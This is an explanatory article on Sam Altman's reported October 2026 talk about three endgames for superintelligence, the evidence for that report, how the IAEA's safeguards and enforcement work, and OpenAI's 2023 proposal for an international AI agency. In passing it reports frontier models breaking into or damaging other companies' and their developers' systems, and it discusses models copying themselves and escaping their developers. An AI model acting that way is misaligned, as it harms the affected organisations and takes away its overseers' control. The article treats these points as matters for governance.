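# Sam Altman's October 2026 support for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA

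## What did Altman tell OpenAI's staff in October 2026?

In October 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, talked to his employees about three ways the world might safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported the talk on 19 October, dated it to the week before, and said the industry had already discussed all three ideas. One was an international agency that enforces safety standards, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Another was a merger of the leading AI developers. In the third, a single company gets so far ahead that it can shut everyone else down. Altman reportedly preferred the agency.

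The companies in question are frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable AI models. They all rely on compute, the computing work needed to train and use a model, or loosely the chips that supply it. Most of those chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images on a screen but which also suit neural networks very well. Building a frontier model takes a great many of them, so chips are an obvious thing for a regulator to track or for a would-be monopolist to take away from its rivals.

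Altman had some reason to raise the subject that month. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had recently broken into or damaged the systems of other companies and of their own developers. According to 龙's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, OpenAI was working intensively on new safety measures before its next major release. The Trump administration was also setting up its first system for policing developers of superintelligence. Altman had complained to staff that the industry had come up with too few workable "speed limits" for AI.

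### The three proposals

The agency is the simplest to state and the vaguest in its details. An international organisation would enforce common safety standards on frontier AI, roughly as the IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Presumably the labs would stay separate companies and go on competing, under rules that somebody outside them could enforce. (The comparison is a loose one, since in nuclear matters the inspections that look for diversion to weapons are separate from the standards for running a plant without accidents.)

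Altman called the merger the "Demis plan", after Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of DeepMind. About ten years earlier, Hassabis had suggested an institution for AI like CERN, the physics laboratory that European states set up in 1954. In the version Altman gave his staff, the big labs would either merge or channel their work through one entity, which would supply new models to participating countries. That goes much further than anything Hassabis has asked for lately. His recent proposal, as 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026) pointed out, is for an industry body that regulates its own members.

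The "Eliezer plan" is named after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety and probably the field's best-known pessimist. The scenario begins with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. One developer achieves this first and becomes enormously rich from the results. It then uses its economic power to deprive every other developer of compute, or "melts everyone else's GPUs", in the phrase that made the headline. The retellings leave out how money would accomplish this, but the developer would presumably buy up the world's supply of chips.

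新智元, a Chinese outlet that covers AI, noted that the merger and the GPU-melting scenario both end with only one place on Earth able to make the strongest AI, even though the first sounds harmonious and the second sounds like winner-takes-all. The companies would get there by signing a contract in the merger and by losing a war in the other scenario. Only the agency would leave several independent developers. Altman reportedly also told staff that he wanted humans to stay in control of the technology and did not want power over the industry to become too concentrated. If he meant that, he would fairly naturally prefer the agency.

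The options also differ in whose consent they need. Altman acknowledged that the agency and the merger would both take large-scale coordination between companies or governments. The Eliezer plan needs a big enough lead but nobody's agreement, so 新智元 treated it as the place where the race ends up if the labs refuse to combine. That inference seems too quick. It holds if recursive self-improvement gives the first lab an advantage that the others can never overcome, but if they can catch up within a few months, failed negotiations just lead to more racing, with several labs roughly level and none far enough ahead to carry out the plan.

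### What he reportedly wanted

Two people familiar with the talk told The Information that Altman seemed to favour the agency. He was much blunter about the single dominant firm, saying "Obviously I think that one's terrible" and explaining that he had listed it only for completeness. *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), from the Pakistani newspaper The News International, quoted that remark from the original story. His opinion of the merger is less clear. The News International reported that he saw it as a possible way to head off an arms race, which may well be right, but the Chinese retellings don't mention this.

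He also gave a rough timetable, reportedly saying that OpenAI would need to decide within the coming year which of the paths to push for. The company had therefore not yet decided in October 2026, whatever Altman himself preferred.

Altman also said that OpenAI could not let itself lose ground to its competitors, which fits least well with the rest of his remarks. According to 虎嗅网's *奥特曼内部讲话曝光* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, he meant that OpenAI could not give up its position while it waited for everyone else to agree. This is consistent with wanting an agency, since a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still refuse to do so alone. But it means that nothing slows down until there is an agreement, and reaching one is the hard part. The Information's follow-up newsletter, *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, predicted that OpenAI would soon learn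 how difficult it is to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to do it together.

### What Yudkowsky wrote about GPUs

Yudkowsky did not propose that a company should destroy its competitors' chips, though Altman's label for the one-firm scenario could easily give that impression. Yudkowsky's actual argument was still drastic.

The phrase goes back to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will kill everyone. Because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing algorithms, he estimated that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. So in his view, one careful lab can't prevent this by holding back or by building something weak and harmless, because a less careful lab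 will build the dangerous thing a little later. Somebody has to stop the others. Yudkowsky called an action big enough to do this a "pivotal act", and he thought it would take a very powerful AI to carry one out.

His usual example of such an act was "burn all GPUs", though in the same passage he wrote that nobody should actually want to do this with a powerful AI. The AI would have to send out nanomachines to find every chip in a hopelessly complicated environment, and he thought making it do that safely would be needlessly difficult. He used the example to show roughly how powerful the AI would need to be, calling it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level of what you'd have to do" to prevent somebody else from destroying the world within six months or three years. He then used it to test other people's safety proposals. If a method couldn't produce a trustworthy AI that was also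 strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs, he considered it too weak to help.

Yudkowsky explained that every pivotal act he knew of was something people won't discuss in polite company, so he chose an example he could truthfully say he did not advocate, burning the GPUs. He did believe, though, that somebody needed to do something nearly as forceful, and that the first actor or few actors to have AGI would have to do it.

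Altman's version keeps the outline, in which one actor gets ahead and takes away the hardware, but changes most of the details. 新智元 noticed that money has replaced the nanomachines. Yudkowsky's act is also supposed to prevent human extinction, while Altman's scenario ends with one company controlling advanced AI. The largest difference is probably the obstacle. In Altman's scenario a company only has to come first, whereas in *AGI Ruin* nobody knows how to build an AI that is both strong enough for the job and safe to switch on. *AGI Ruin* argues at length that nobody is on course to find out, which makes "plan" a strange word for what it describes.

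Some people inside OpenAI took the name as a dig at Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, according to one person familiar with the matter. Yudkowsky has ties to central figures at Anthropic. This account describes only how some employees interpreted the remark, which may have been a joke. The summary at the top of 龙's article said Altman himself had hinted that the scenario involved Anthropic, although the article's own text attributed that reading to staff. None of the retellings quotes Altman as naming Anthropic as the firm that would do the melting.

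### How good is the evidence?

There is no public transcript of the talk. The public accounts are a report in The Information by Stephanie Palazzolo and Amir Efrati, and articles in other outlets that retold it. Palazzolo and Efrati relied on unnamed people "familiar with" the talk, a description that can cover both people who attended and people who only heard about it secondhand.

The four retellings agree on the main points: the three scenarios, the two nicknames, the GPU phrase and the preference for an agency. Because all four come from the same article and the same few people, their agreement is good evidence of what The Information printed, but almost no further evidence that its sources remembered correctly.

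Altman's reported preference for the agency became firmer as the story was retold. 新智元 wrote that he "seemed" to favour it, which is reportedly how the two sources put it. The body of 龙's article said he leaned towards it, while the summary above the article said he explicitly supported it. The News International also added a reason, that global oversight was the most balanced approach to safety. The retellings also disagree about when he complained about "speed limits". 新智元 placed the complaint in the meeting itself, and 虎嗅网 placed it in some earlier internal remarks.

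The most important additions concern what the agency would do. The News International described audits before a model's release and independent verification across all frontier labs. 虎嗅网 described capability thresholds, under which a lab could continue its research freely until a model reached a certain level of ability, and would then have to accept inspection. These are sensible features, and Altman may have mentioned them, but the writers more likely added them, since each detail appears in only one retelling. Inspections, audits and thresholds all appear in the post on governing superintelligence that Altman and two colleagues published in May 2023, which 虎嗅网 summarised a few lines later. 虎嗅网 also acknowledged that the talk gave no clear answer on whether the agency could enter a lab, examine an unreleased model or make a company postpone a launch. If Altman left those questions open,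 he probably did not specify what would trigger an inspection.

So Altman very likely gave the talk and went through these three scenarios. He probably also leaned towards the agency, and part of the evidence for this is that he has said similar things in public. In a keynote speech summarised in dig.watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he suggested that the world may need global coordination mechanisms like the IAEA. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 23 September 2026, a few weeks before the staff meeting, he told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk from AI is acceptable and called for global standards. But any claim about the agency's particular design would be close to guesswork if it rested on the October talk alone.

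### A preference, a proposal and a commitment

Even if the account is entirely accurate, it describes only a chief executive telling his staff which of three options he liked best. 虎嗅网 noted that this was not an official statement of OpenAI's strategy. A published proposal is stronger evidence of a company's position, because the company chose the wording and outsiders can hold it to what it wrote.

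OpenAI published a proposal about six weeks later, on 30 November. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would agree on those limits together, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. But Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that labs kept to the rules, or what would happen to a lab that broke them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. An agency's job would be to check and enforce the rules, so the option that Altman reportedly favoured in front of his staff was more demanding on this point than the one he signed in public.

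A commitment would go further than either, since it would bind OpenAI to accept some disadvantage, such as letting inspectors see its unreleased models or delaying a launch when an outside body told it to. The November post has one sentence of roughly this kind, in which Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future. They called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. Their wording leaves OpenAI to judge when that control is at stake. In the retellings of the October talk, Altman does not promise that OpenAI would submit to an agency's decisions, and he says that the company could not risk falling behind.

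## What is the International Atomic Energy Agency, and what can it enforce?

The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna with 180 member states and about 2,500 staff. It helps countries use nuclear technology for power, medicine and farming, and checks that they don't use it to make bombs. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of these checks. Altman reportedly wanted an agency that enforces safety standards, which is a different job that the IAEA has very little power to do.

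### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States first proposed a much stronger agency than the IAEA. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, who represented the Truman administration at the United Nations, presented a plan for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. It would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. Violators would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. By the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

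In *Inside the IAEA, where the world's nuclear order is secured*, Di Sario (2026) traces the agency to President Dwight Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Eisenhower proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and took effect in July 1957. Much of the Statute still describes this fuel bank, including how members deposit material, how the agency stores it, and what conditions, such as inspection, a country must accept to receive some. But most countries bought their reactors and fuel from each other, so the agency never controlled the supply or gained the leverage that control would have given it.

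The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 gave countries another reason to let inspectors in. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. These are the declarations, measurements and inspections used to verify that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. In return, these states kept their right of access to civilian nuclear technology. The UK government (2025), speaking for four Western countries, said this right depends on full compliance with the treaty. The states that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate towards disarmament, and many other members think they have broken that promise.

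The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. It does not oblige them to accept inspections, but they have volunteered some civilian facilities, and the IAEA applies safeguards at some of them. India, Pakistan and Israel have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Most inspections therefore take place in countries without nuclear weapons. An exact copy of this arrangement for AI would presumably exempt the United States and China, where most of the frontier labs are.

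### How safeguards work

The Statute lets the IAEA inspect only material that the agency has supplied and anything else that a state asks it to inspect. The NPT fills most of this gap by requiring each non-weapon state to sign a legally binding safeguards agreement with the agency. By mid-2025 the IAEA had agreements in force with 191 states, though three members of the NPT still had none.

When a country without nuclear weapons opens a plant that makes reactor fuel, its government first sends the IAEA the plant's design and a declaration of all the nuclear material in the country. After that, it reports how much material arrives at the plant, how much leaves and how much remains. The plant records its uranium and plutonium in grams, much as a bank records money, and IAEA staff check the government's reports against those records.

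Inspectors then visit to check whether the state's declaration is correct. One of them, Pablo Alvarez Casado, explained in an article from the IAEA that they want to know how much material a facility holds and what the operator is doing with it. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send samples to laboratories. On a routine visit under a standard NPT agreement, they go to agreed points in declared facilities, and they usually can't search elsewhere in the country.

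Counting everything again at each visit would take too long, so inspectors put tamper-evident seals on containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact and the recordings have no gaps, the last count is still valid. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge". If it is lost, inspectors have to count again, and until they do, the agency doesn't know what is there.

Finally, analysts in Vienna combine all this with satellite images and other information, and once a year the agency draws a conclusion about each state. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 visits and other field checks at over 1,300 sites. Its Department of Safeguards wrote in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) that its mission is to deter proliferation "through the risk of early detection". Inspectors don't guard the material and could not stop a government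 from taking it. They can only make it likely that other governments find out in time to react.

### How much is too much, and how soon is soon enough?

The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by using a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, after allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. The thresholds are not especially cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

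The deadlines depend on how much work remains before the material is usable in a weapon. The IAEA (2025) reminded Iran in a letter that its goal is to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within one month. The goal is also one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

Accounting alone often can't meet these goals. At the end of each period, staff calculate the "material unaccounted for":

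(opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

With perfect instruments and no theft or loss, the balance would be zero, but real instruments are slightly off. If a plant handles 800 kg of plutonium a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty on the year's balance is 8 kg, enough for one bomb.

If the 8 kg measurement error is a standard deviation and the errors follow a normal distribution, inspectors who want no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm must ignore any apparent shortfall below about 13 kg. A theft of 8 kg would then trigger the alarm only about a quarter of the time. For inspectors to catch that theft 95% of the time with the same rate of false alarms, the plant would have to cut its measurement error to about 0.3%.

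Balancing the accounts every month makes a sudden theft easier to detect, because only about 67 kg passes through in a month and the error falls below 1 kg. A patient thief could still take two-thirds of a kilogram each month. If each month's errors were independent, they would partly cancel over the year and the theft would become detectable, but a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction each time. The error is also larger at larger plants. Japan designed its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, and 1% of that is enough for ten bombs.

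This is why the IAEA needs seals, cameras and people on site as well as accounts. Compute that a lab has already used would be harder to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can't weigh it.

### What Iraq hid

All these checks start from what the state has declared. Iraq joined the NPT and let inspectors visit its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, where the declared material was in order. Meanwhile it was secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The inspectors learned how large the programme was only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

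The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its Board approved in 1997. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors also get "complementary access" to places outside the declared facilities, often at a day's notice, and can wipe surfaces there for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Inspectors used this access in Iran in 2019 and 2020, and the IAEA reported man-made uranium particles at three places that Iran had never declared.

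In a June 2026 statement to the agency's Board, the EU called the protocols indispensable for credible assurance that a country has no undeclared material or activities. If a state has both kinds of agreement, the agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the nuclear material in the country is in peaceful use. It had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63.

But the protocol is voluntary, and in mid-2025, 47 of the states with safeguards agreements had still not brought it into force. Iran applied it for several years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021. A government with something to hide has an obvious reason not to sign, although refusing also makes other governments suspicious.

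### From a finding to a penalty

Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report any violation to the director general, currently Rafael Grossi, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. The Board decides by majority vote whether the inspected state has failed to comply. If it has, the Board calls on the state to remedy the violation and reports it to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

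If the state does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off IAEA assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members provided. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds majority. The agency has no other penalties, so it can't fine a government, shut a plant or impose trade sanctions. These measures might have hurt if the IAEA had become the world's main supplier of nuclear fuel, but a government that is prepared to risk sanctions or war for a bomb can probably do without the agency's technical assistance.

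The judgement of non-compliance is partly political, since governments make it. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it almost to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but took no further action. A year later it found Iran in non-compliance over nearly two decades of hidden nuclear work. There was a decent case for treating them differently, because the South Korean experiments were very small and the government cooperated, but the Statute sets no threshold for non-compliance. The Board had made six findings of non-compliance by 2022, according to VCDNP (2022), a disarmament research centre in Vienna.

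Only the Security Council can go further, by ordering sanctions or authorising force. Its five permanent members, each with a veto, are also the five countries that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states. Baruch had wanted to abolish the veto for nuclear violations, but the system that governments eventually accepted keeps it.

### The record in Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Ordinary safeguards failed in Iraq, but the inspections that followed are some of the best evidence in favour of inspection. In April 1991 the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons programme and gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in the country. Over the next few years the inspectors uncovered the programme and dismantled it. They went back in late 2002, and in March 2003 the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Council that they had found no sign that Iraq had revived it.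 He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded within two weeks.

Iraq accepted those terms because it had just lost a war, so we can't infer much from the case about what a government would agree to voluntarily. It is still some evidence that inspectors can reach the right conclusions when they have enough access, although powerful states may ignore those conclusions.

In North Korea, inspectors found early signs of undeclared plutonium production. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated a very small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the IAEA's samples indicated that it had done so several times. The agency asked to inspect two waste sites, and North Korea refused. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board reported the refusal to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate. In 1994 the Board suspended most technical assistance to North Korea, which left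 the IAEA within days.

A 1994 deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme, with inspectors on site. The deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and tested a bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed sanctions, which have not made it disarm. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's goals. It's hard to blame the agency's measurements for this failure, since it detected the violation thirteen years before the first test. Other governments could not agree on a response that worked.

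Iran is the current example. Before June 2025, inspectors knew precisely that its declared stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. Weapons usually need about 90%. At 60%, that stock contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. This is consistent with Grossi's warning, repeated in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from it if it chose to.

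On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance again. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States later joined. On 2 July Iran's president approved a law to halt cooperation with the agency, according to a timeline by CNN (2026). By November inspectors were back at many of the undamaged facilities but had no access to the bombed ones, according to Grossi's statement to the Board that month, issued by the IAEA (2025). The agency halted all its field work in Iran in February 2026, the month a new war began. In a June statement for the IAEA (2026), Grossi reported a single inspection since then, at the Bushehr power plant.

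That same month the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that inspections would go ahead, but they did not resume at the bombed sites. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council (IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), almost fifteen months after the finding of non-compliance. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to the Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. Two of the three votes against came from Russia and China, which can each veto any action by the Council.

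As of mid-November, the agency's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, Grossi told the Board, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors should normally check Iran's stockpile every month, but they had not verified it for about a year and a half. Iran had told the agency about an enrichment plant at Isfahan in June 2025, but the agency still did not know its exact location. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on the day the bombing started. Iran's government argued that normal safeguards were impossible while the American president kept threatening to attack. On 29 November, the head of Iran's nuclear programme ruled out inspections while the country was under threat and the IAEA refused to condemn the strikes, according to the Iranian state broadcaster's *Iran’s nuclear chief* (Press TV, 2026).

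Satellites have not filled the gap. Early in 2026 the agency observed activity at the enrichment sites in Natanz and Fordow, PBS reported, but could not confirm what it was for without going inside. The IAEA (2026) warned Iran in January that, without declarations and access, it would be unable to conclude that nobody had diverted the material. (That isn't a finding that somebody had.)

Iran's refusal to grant access is the immediate reason the agency can't see its nuclear programme. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to grant it. But the bombing also badly damaged the inspections. Two governments decided that diplomacy and inspection were too weak a response and used force, which damaged the programme but left nobody outside Iran able to measure it. Even if the strikes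 were justified, that is a serious loss.

These are the worst cases, and a fair test would include the dozens of countries where inspectors have found nothing alarming. But most of those countries probably never wanted a bomb. Safeguards have helped reassure their neighbours and may have deterred a few governments that were tempted to build one, but nobody knows how many.

### Money and inspectors

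The IAEA does all this on a small budget. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. Nuclear verification gets €171.4 million of this, or roughly €900,000 for each state under safeguards. Because prices have risen, the flat budget amounts to a cut of 3.8% a year against what the agency's staff originally proposed. The G-77 and China (2026), a group of developing countries, noted in May that the 2027 draft was also flat.

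Even that money doesn't arrive reliably. Members still owed €124.2 million of their dues for 2025, nearly a third of the total, according to the EU. In June 2026 Grossi warned that the agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August, and the EU (2026) told the Board that more than half of the members had not yet paid that year's contributions. The agency was still operating in September, when its inspectors were at Bushehr. The United States and China together are due to pay 45% of the budget and have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, from APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy experts. An AI agency funded the same way would depend most on the United States and China, where it would also have the most to inspect.

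The IAEA's published counts of inspectors are some years old. An issue of the IAEA Bulletin gave about 275 who regularly go into the field, among around 870 safeguards staff. Inspectors spent over 14,000 days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International, or roughly 50 days for each of the 275. Another IAEA page counted about 385 designated inspectors, a wider group with authority to inspect. It put recruitment at only 15 to 25 a year, with five or six months of training before their first assignment, so an AI agency could not hire a similar staff in a few months, even if governments paid for it.

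### Safety standards are another matter

The IAEA budgeted €42.8 million for nuclear safety and security in 2026, a quarter of what it budgeted for verification. "Safety" means preventing accidents, and "security" means preventing theft and sabotage. The agency publishes detailed safety standards for things like reactor design, radiation doses and waste, and many countries copy them into their own laws. But it mostly can't make anyone follow them.

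Under Article III of the Statute, the standards apply to the IAEA's own operations and to work that uses materials, equipment or information from the agency. Otherwise they apply only if a state asks. For the agency's own projects, the Statute lets it examine a reactor's design, require safety measures and send inspectors to check whether the operator is following them. These powers are about as close as the Statute comes to the agency Altman reportedly described, and they depend on the country wanting something the IAEA supplies. They don't cover an ordinary power station, built with a foreign company's technology or the country's own.

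Only national regulators can order an unsafe reactor to close. The IAEA sends teams to review the regulators' work, but only when invited, and their advice isn't binding. In 2007 one of these teams advised Japan to clarify the roles of its two nuclear safety bodies. Japan replaced both with a single independent regulator in 2012, the year after the Fukushima disaster.

Governments made some safety duties binding after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety sets out duties for its members that include maintaining an independent regulator. Each country writes a report on its own civilian nuclear power plants, and the others read it and ask questions at a meeting, normally every three years. The convention provides for no inspections or penalties, so a country that performs badly faces mainly embarrassment. A sister convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste works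 in the same way. The IAEA states that responsibility for nuclear security within a country "rests entirely with that State".

The IAEA's safety work is still useful, because operators have strong reasons of their own to avoid a meltdown, and advice may be most of what they need. When a drone strike in May 2026 damaged the power supply at the Barakah plant in the United Arab Emirates, the staff on shift responded well, and Grossi pointed out that the IAEA had trained them. In Ukraine, the agency had no authority to order either side to stop shooting, but it negotiated local ceasefires so that workers could repair power lines to the Zaporizhzhia plant.

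But offering safety help only on request would work poorly in a race, where each company fears it will lose the lead if it takes more care. To enforce safety standards on AI labs, an international body would need both rules for developing AI without disasters, like the IAEA's safety standards for reactors, and inspectors with a legal right to enter, like those under IAEA safeguards. The IAEA keeps these two functions largely separate. The new body would also need a better way than the IAEA has to deal with governments that refuse to comply.

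### Four powers

"Enforcement" is too vague for comparing such proposals because it covers four powers that an agency can have separately. Setting standards means deciding what developers must or must not do. Inspecting means getting access to the sites, records and systems that show what they are actually doing. Judging compliance means deciding from that evidence whether someone has broken the rules. Responding to a breach means making the violator stop or penalizing them.

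In nuclear safety, the IAEA sets standards, inspects mostly by invitation, and leaves binding judgements and penalties to national regulators. Under safeguards, it has the right to inspect and its Board judges compliance, but it leaves any serious response to the Security Council or to governments acting on their own. A proposal for an AI agency can describe standards and inspections in detail without naming anyone who could make a lab stop.

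## What did OpenAI's leaders propose in 2023?

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee about how Congress should regulate AI, and mostly described an American agency. Six days later, he published a short post on governing superintelligence with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that described an international agency. The two plans have a lot in common, but only the plan for an American agency included a penalty.

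### The Senate hearing

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman first proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards that required models to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Finally, he wanted independent experts to audit models against the standards, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

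Senator Lindsey Graham thought the threat of losing a licence would give companies a good reason to behave, and Altman agreed that an agency should clearly be able to revoke licences. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both about the need for a new agency and wanted existing regulators to control particular uses of AI.

The IAEA came up when Senator Dick Durbin asked what an American agency could do about AI from abroad. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher, said he would like an international agency but that the diplomacy was beyond him. Altman supported him, saying that the United States should act first but that the rules had to be global to be effective. He admitted that this sounded naive and offered the IAEA as a precedent.

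Altman thought the idea could work because only a few companies make competitive GPUs and the United States has power over them, so it could set standards that other countries would have to go along with. The IAEA never gained that kind of leverage over nuclear fuel. When Graham raised the problem of China, Altman replied that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of controls had global effect.

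### Which projects would the agency cover?

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) set out, in about 800 words, what its three authors called their initial thinking. It said that within ten years AI might surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. It argued that the world would therefore probably eventually need "something like an IAEA", with authority over "any effort above a certain capability (or resources like compute) threshold".

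Read literally, "any effort" includes companies, universities and secret military projects in every country. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty excuses five countries from compulsory inspections, but the post has no such exemption. It also doesn't suggest how inspectors would get into a military laboratory, so perhaps OpenAI's leaders weren't thinking about military projects.

Altman had already discussed the threshold with Senator Jon Ossoff. He said the easiest method would be to base it on the amount of compute that goes into a model, but the regulator would have to adjust the figure as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create a new biological agent. He thought this would be more accurate but harder.

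A capability threshold is better at picking out dangerous models, but it may do so late, because a lab may not discover what a model can do until training is well under way. A compute threshold gives earlier warning, because a lab can estimate compute before training starts, but it goes out of date as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a lab could use an eighth of the compute to match the model that originally triggered inspection. The agency would miss the new model unless someone had lowered the threshold.

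The authors wanted companies and open-source projects to be able to develop systems below the threshold without licences or audits. They thought existing systems posed risks similar to those of other internet technologies. Altman had also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for systems approaching AGI, not for existing models. Ordinary law would still have applied to those models. In his written answers to the senators, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman pointed out that many laws already applied to OpenAI's products.

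But Quartz said it was unclear which types of models the exemption covered, and The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* noted that OpenAI's leaders had not specified what they meant by superintelligence. By the leaders' own description of the risks, the agency would have had nothing to inspect in 2023, at OpenAI or anywhere else. OpenAI therefore gave up little by making the proposal, though it could still have been a good one.

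The proposal also limited the agency to existential risk, meaning the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and left each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say. That seems wise, because governments that will never agree about free speech might still agree to prevent human extinction. The IAEA's inspectors have a similarly narrow job.

### What could it do to a lab?

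The agency would be able to inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers comply with safety standards, restrict how widely they deploy a system, and set levels of security. Security presumably means protecting a model's weights, the numbers a lab obtains by training, which a thief could use to run the model on other computers. The list of powers ends with "etc.", so it isn't exhaustive.

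The post describes inspection in more detail than the other three powers that an enforcer needs. It assumes that safety standards would exist but does not say who would write them. The word "test" suggests that the agency's own technical staff would decide whether a lab had complied, which would probably be quicker than a vote by the IAEA's Board. But the post does not name a decision-maker or provide a way to appeal.

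If a lab broke the rules, the agency could order it to restrict a model's release, a stronger power than the IAEA has over unsafe reactors. The post does not say what would happen if the lab ignored the order. At the hearing, Altman said the lab would lose its licence, but the post mentions licences only when describing who would not need one.

The list also contains no explicit power to halt a training run. A restriction on deployment applies only after a model is built, and if the worry is that a system will escape from its developers, the danger starts before then. Altman went further in his opening statement to the Senate, suggesting licences for developing powerful models as well as releasing them.

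The post gives no date for the agency beyond "eventually", and it doesn't specify membership, voting rules, a budget or penalties. An 800-word post can't be expected to cover all of that, but these details are too important to leave until later. The Baruch Plan failed partly over a veto, and the IAEA's worst problems have come from what its members would or wouldn't fund and vote for.

The post gave one reason to think the agency was feasible. Tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" and offered "some hope" of putting the idea into practice, presumably because a large training run is hard to hide. The post leaves open the technical question of whether such tracking would work.

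They also suggested that companies begin by voluntarily doing some of what an agency might later require, and that individual countries then turn this into national rules. This would let work start without a treaty and give the agency procedures that had already been tried. But the companies would also be writing the first version of the rules that later bind them. A company that volunteers early takes on the burden immediately, while its rivals wait to see whether national rules follow, and the proposal included nothing to ensure that they would.

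### A speed limit for the frontier

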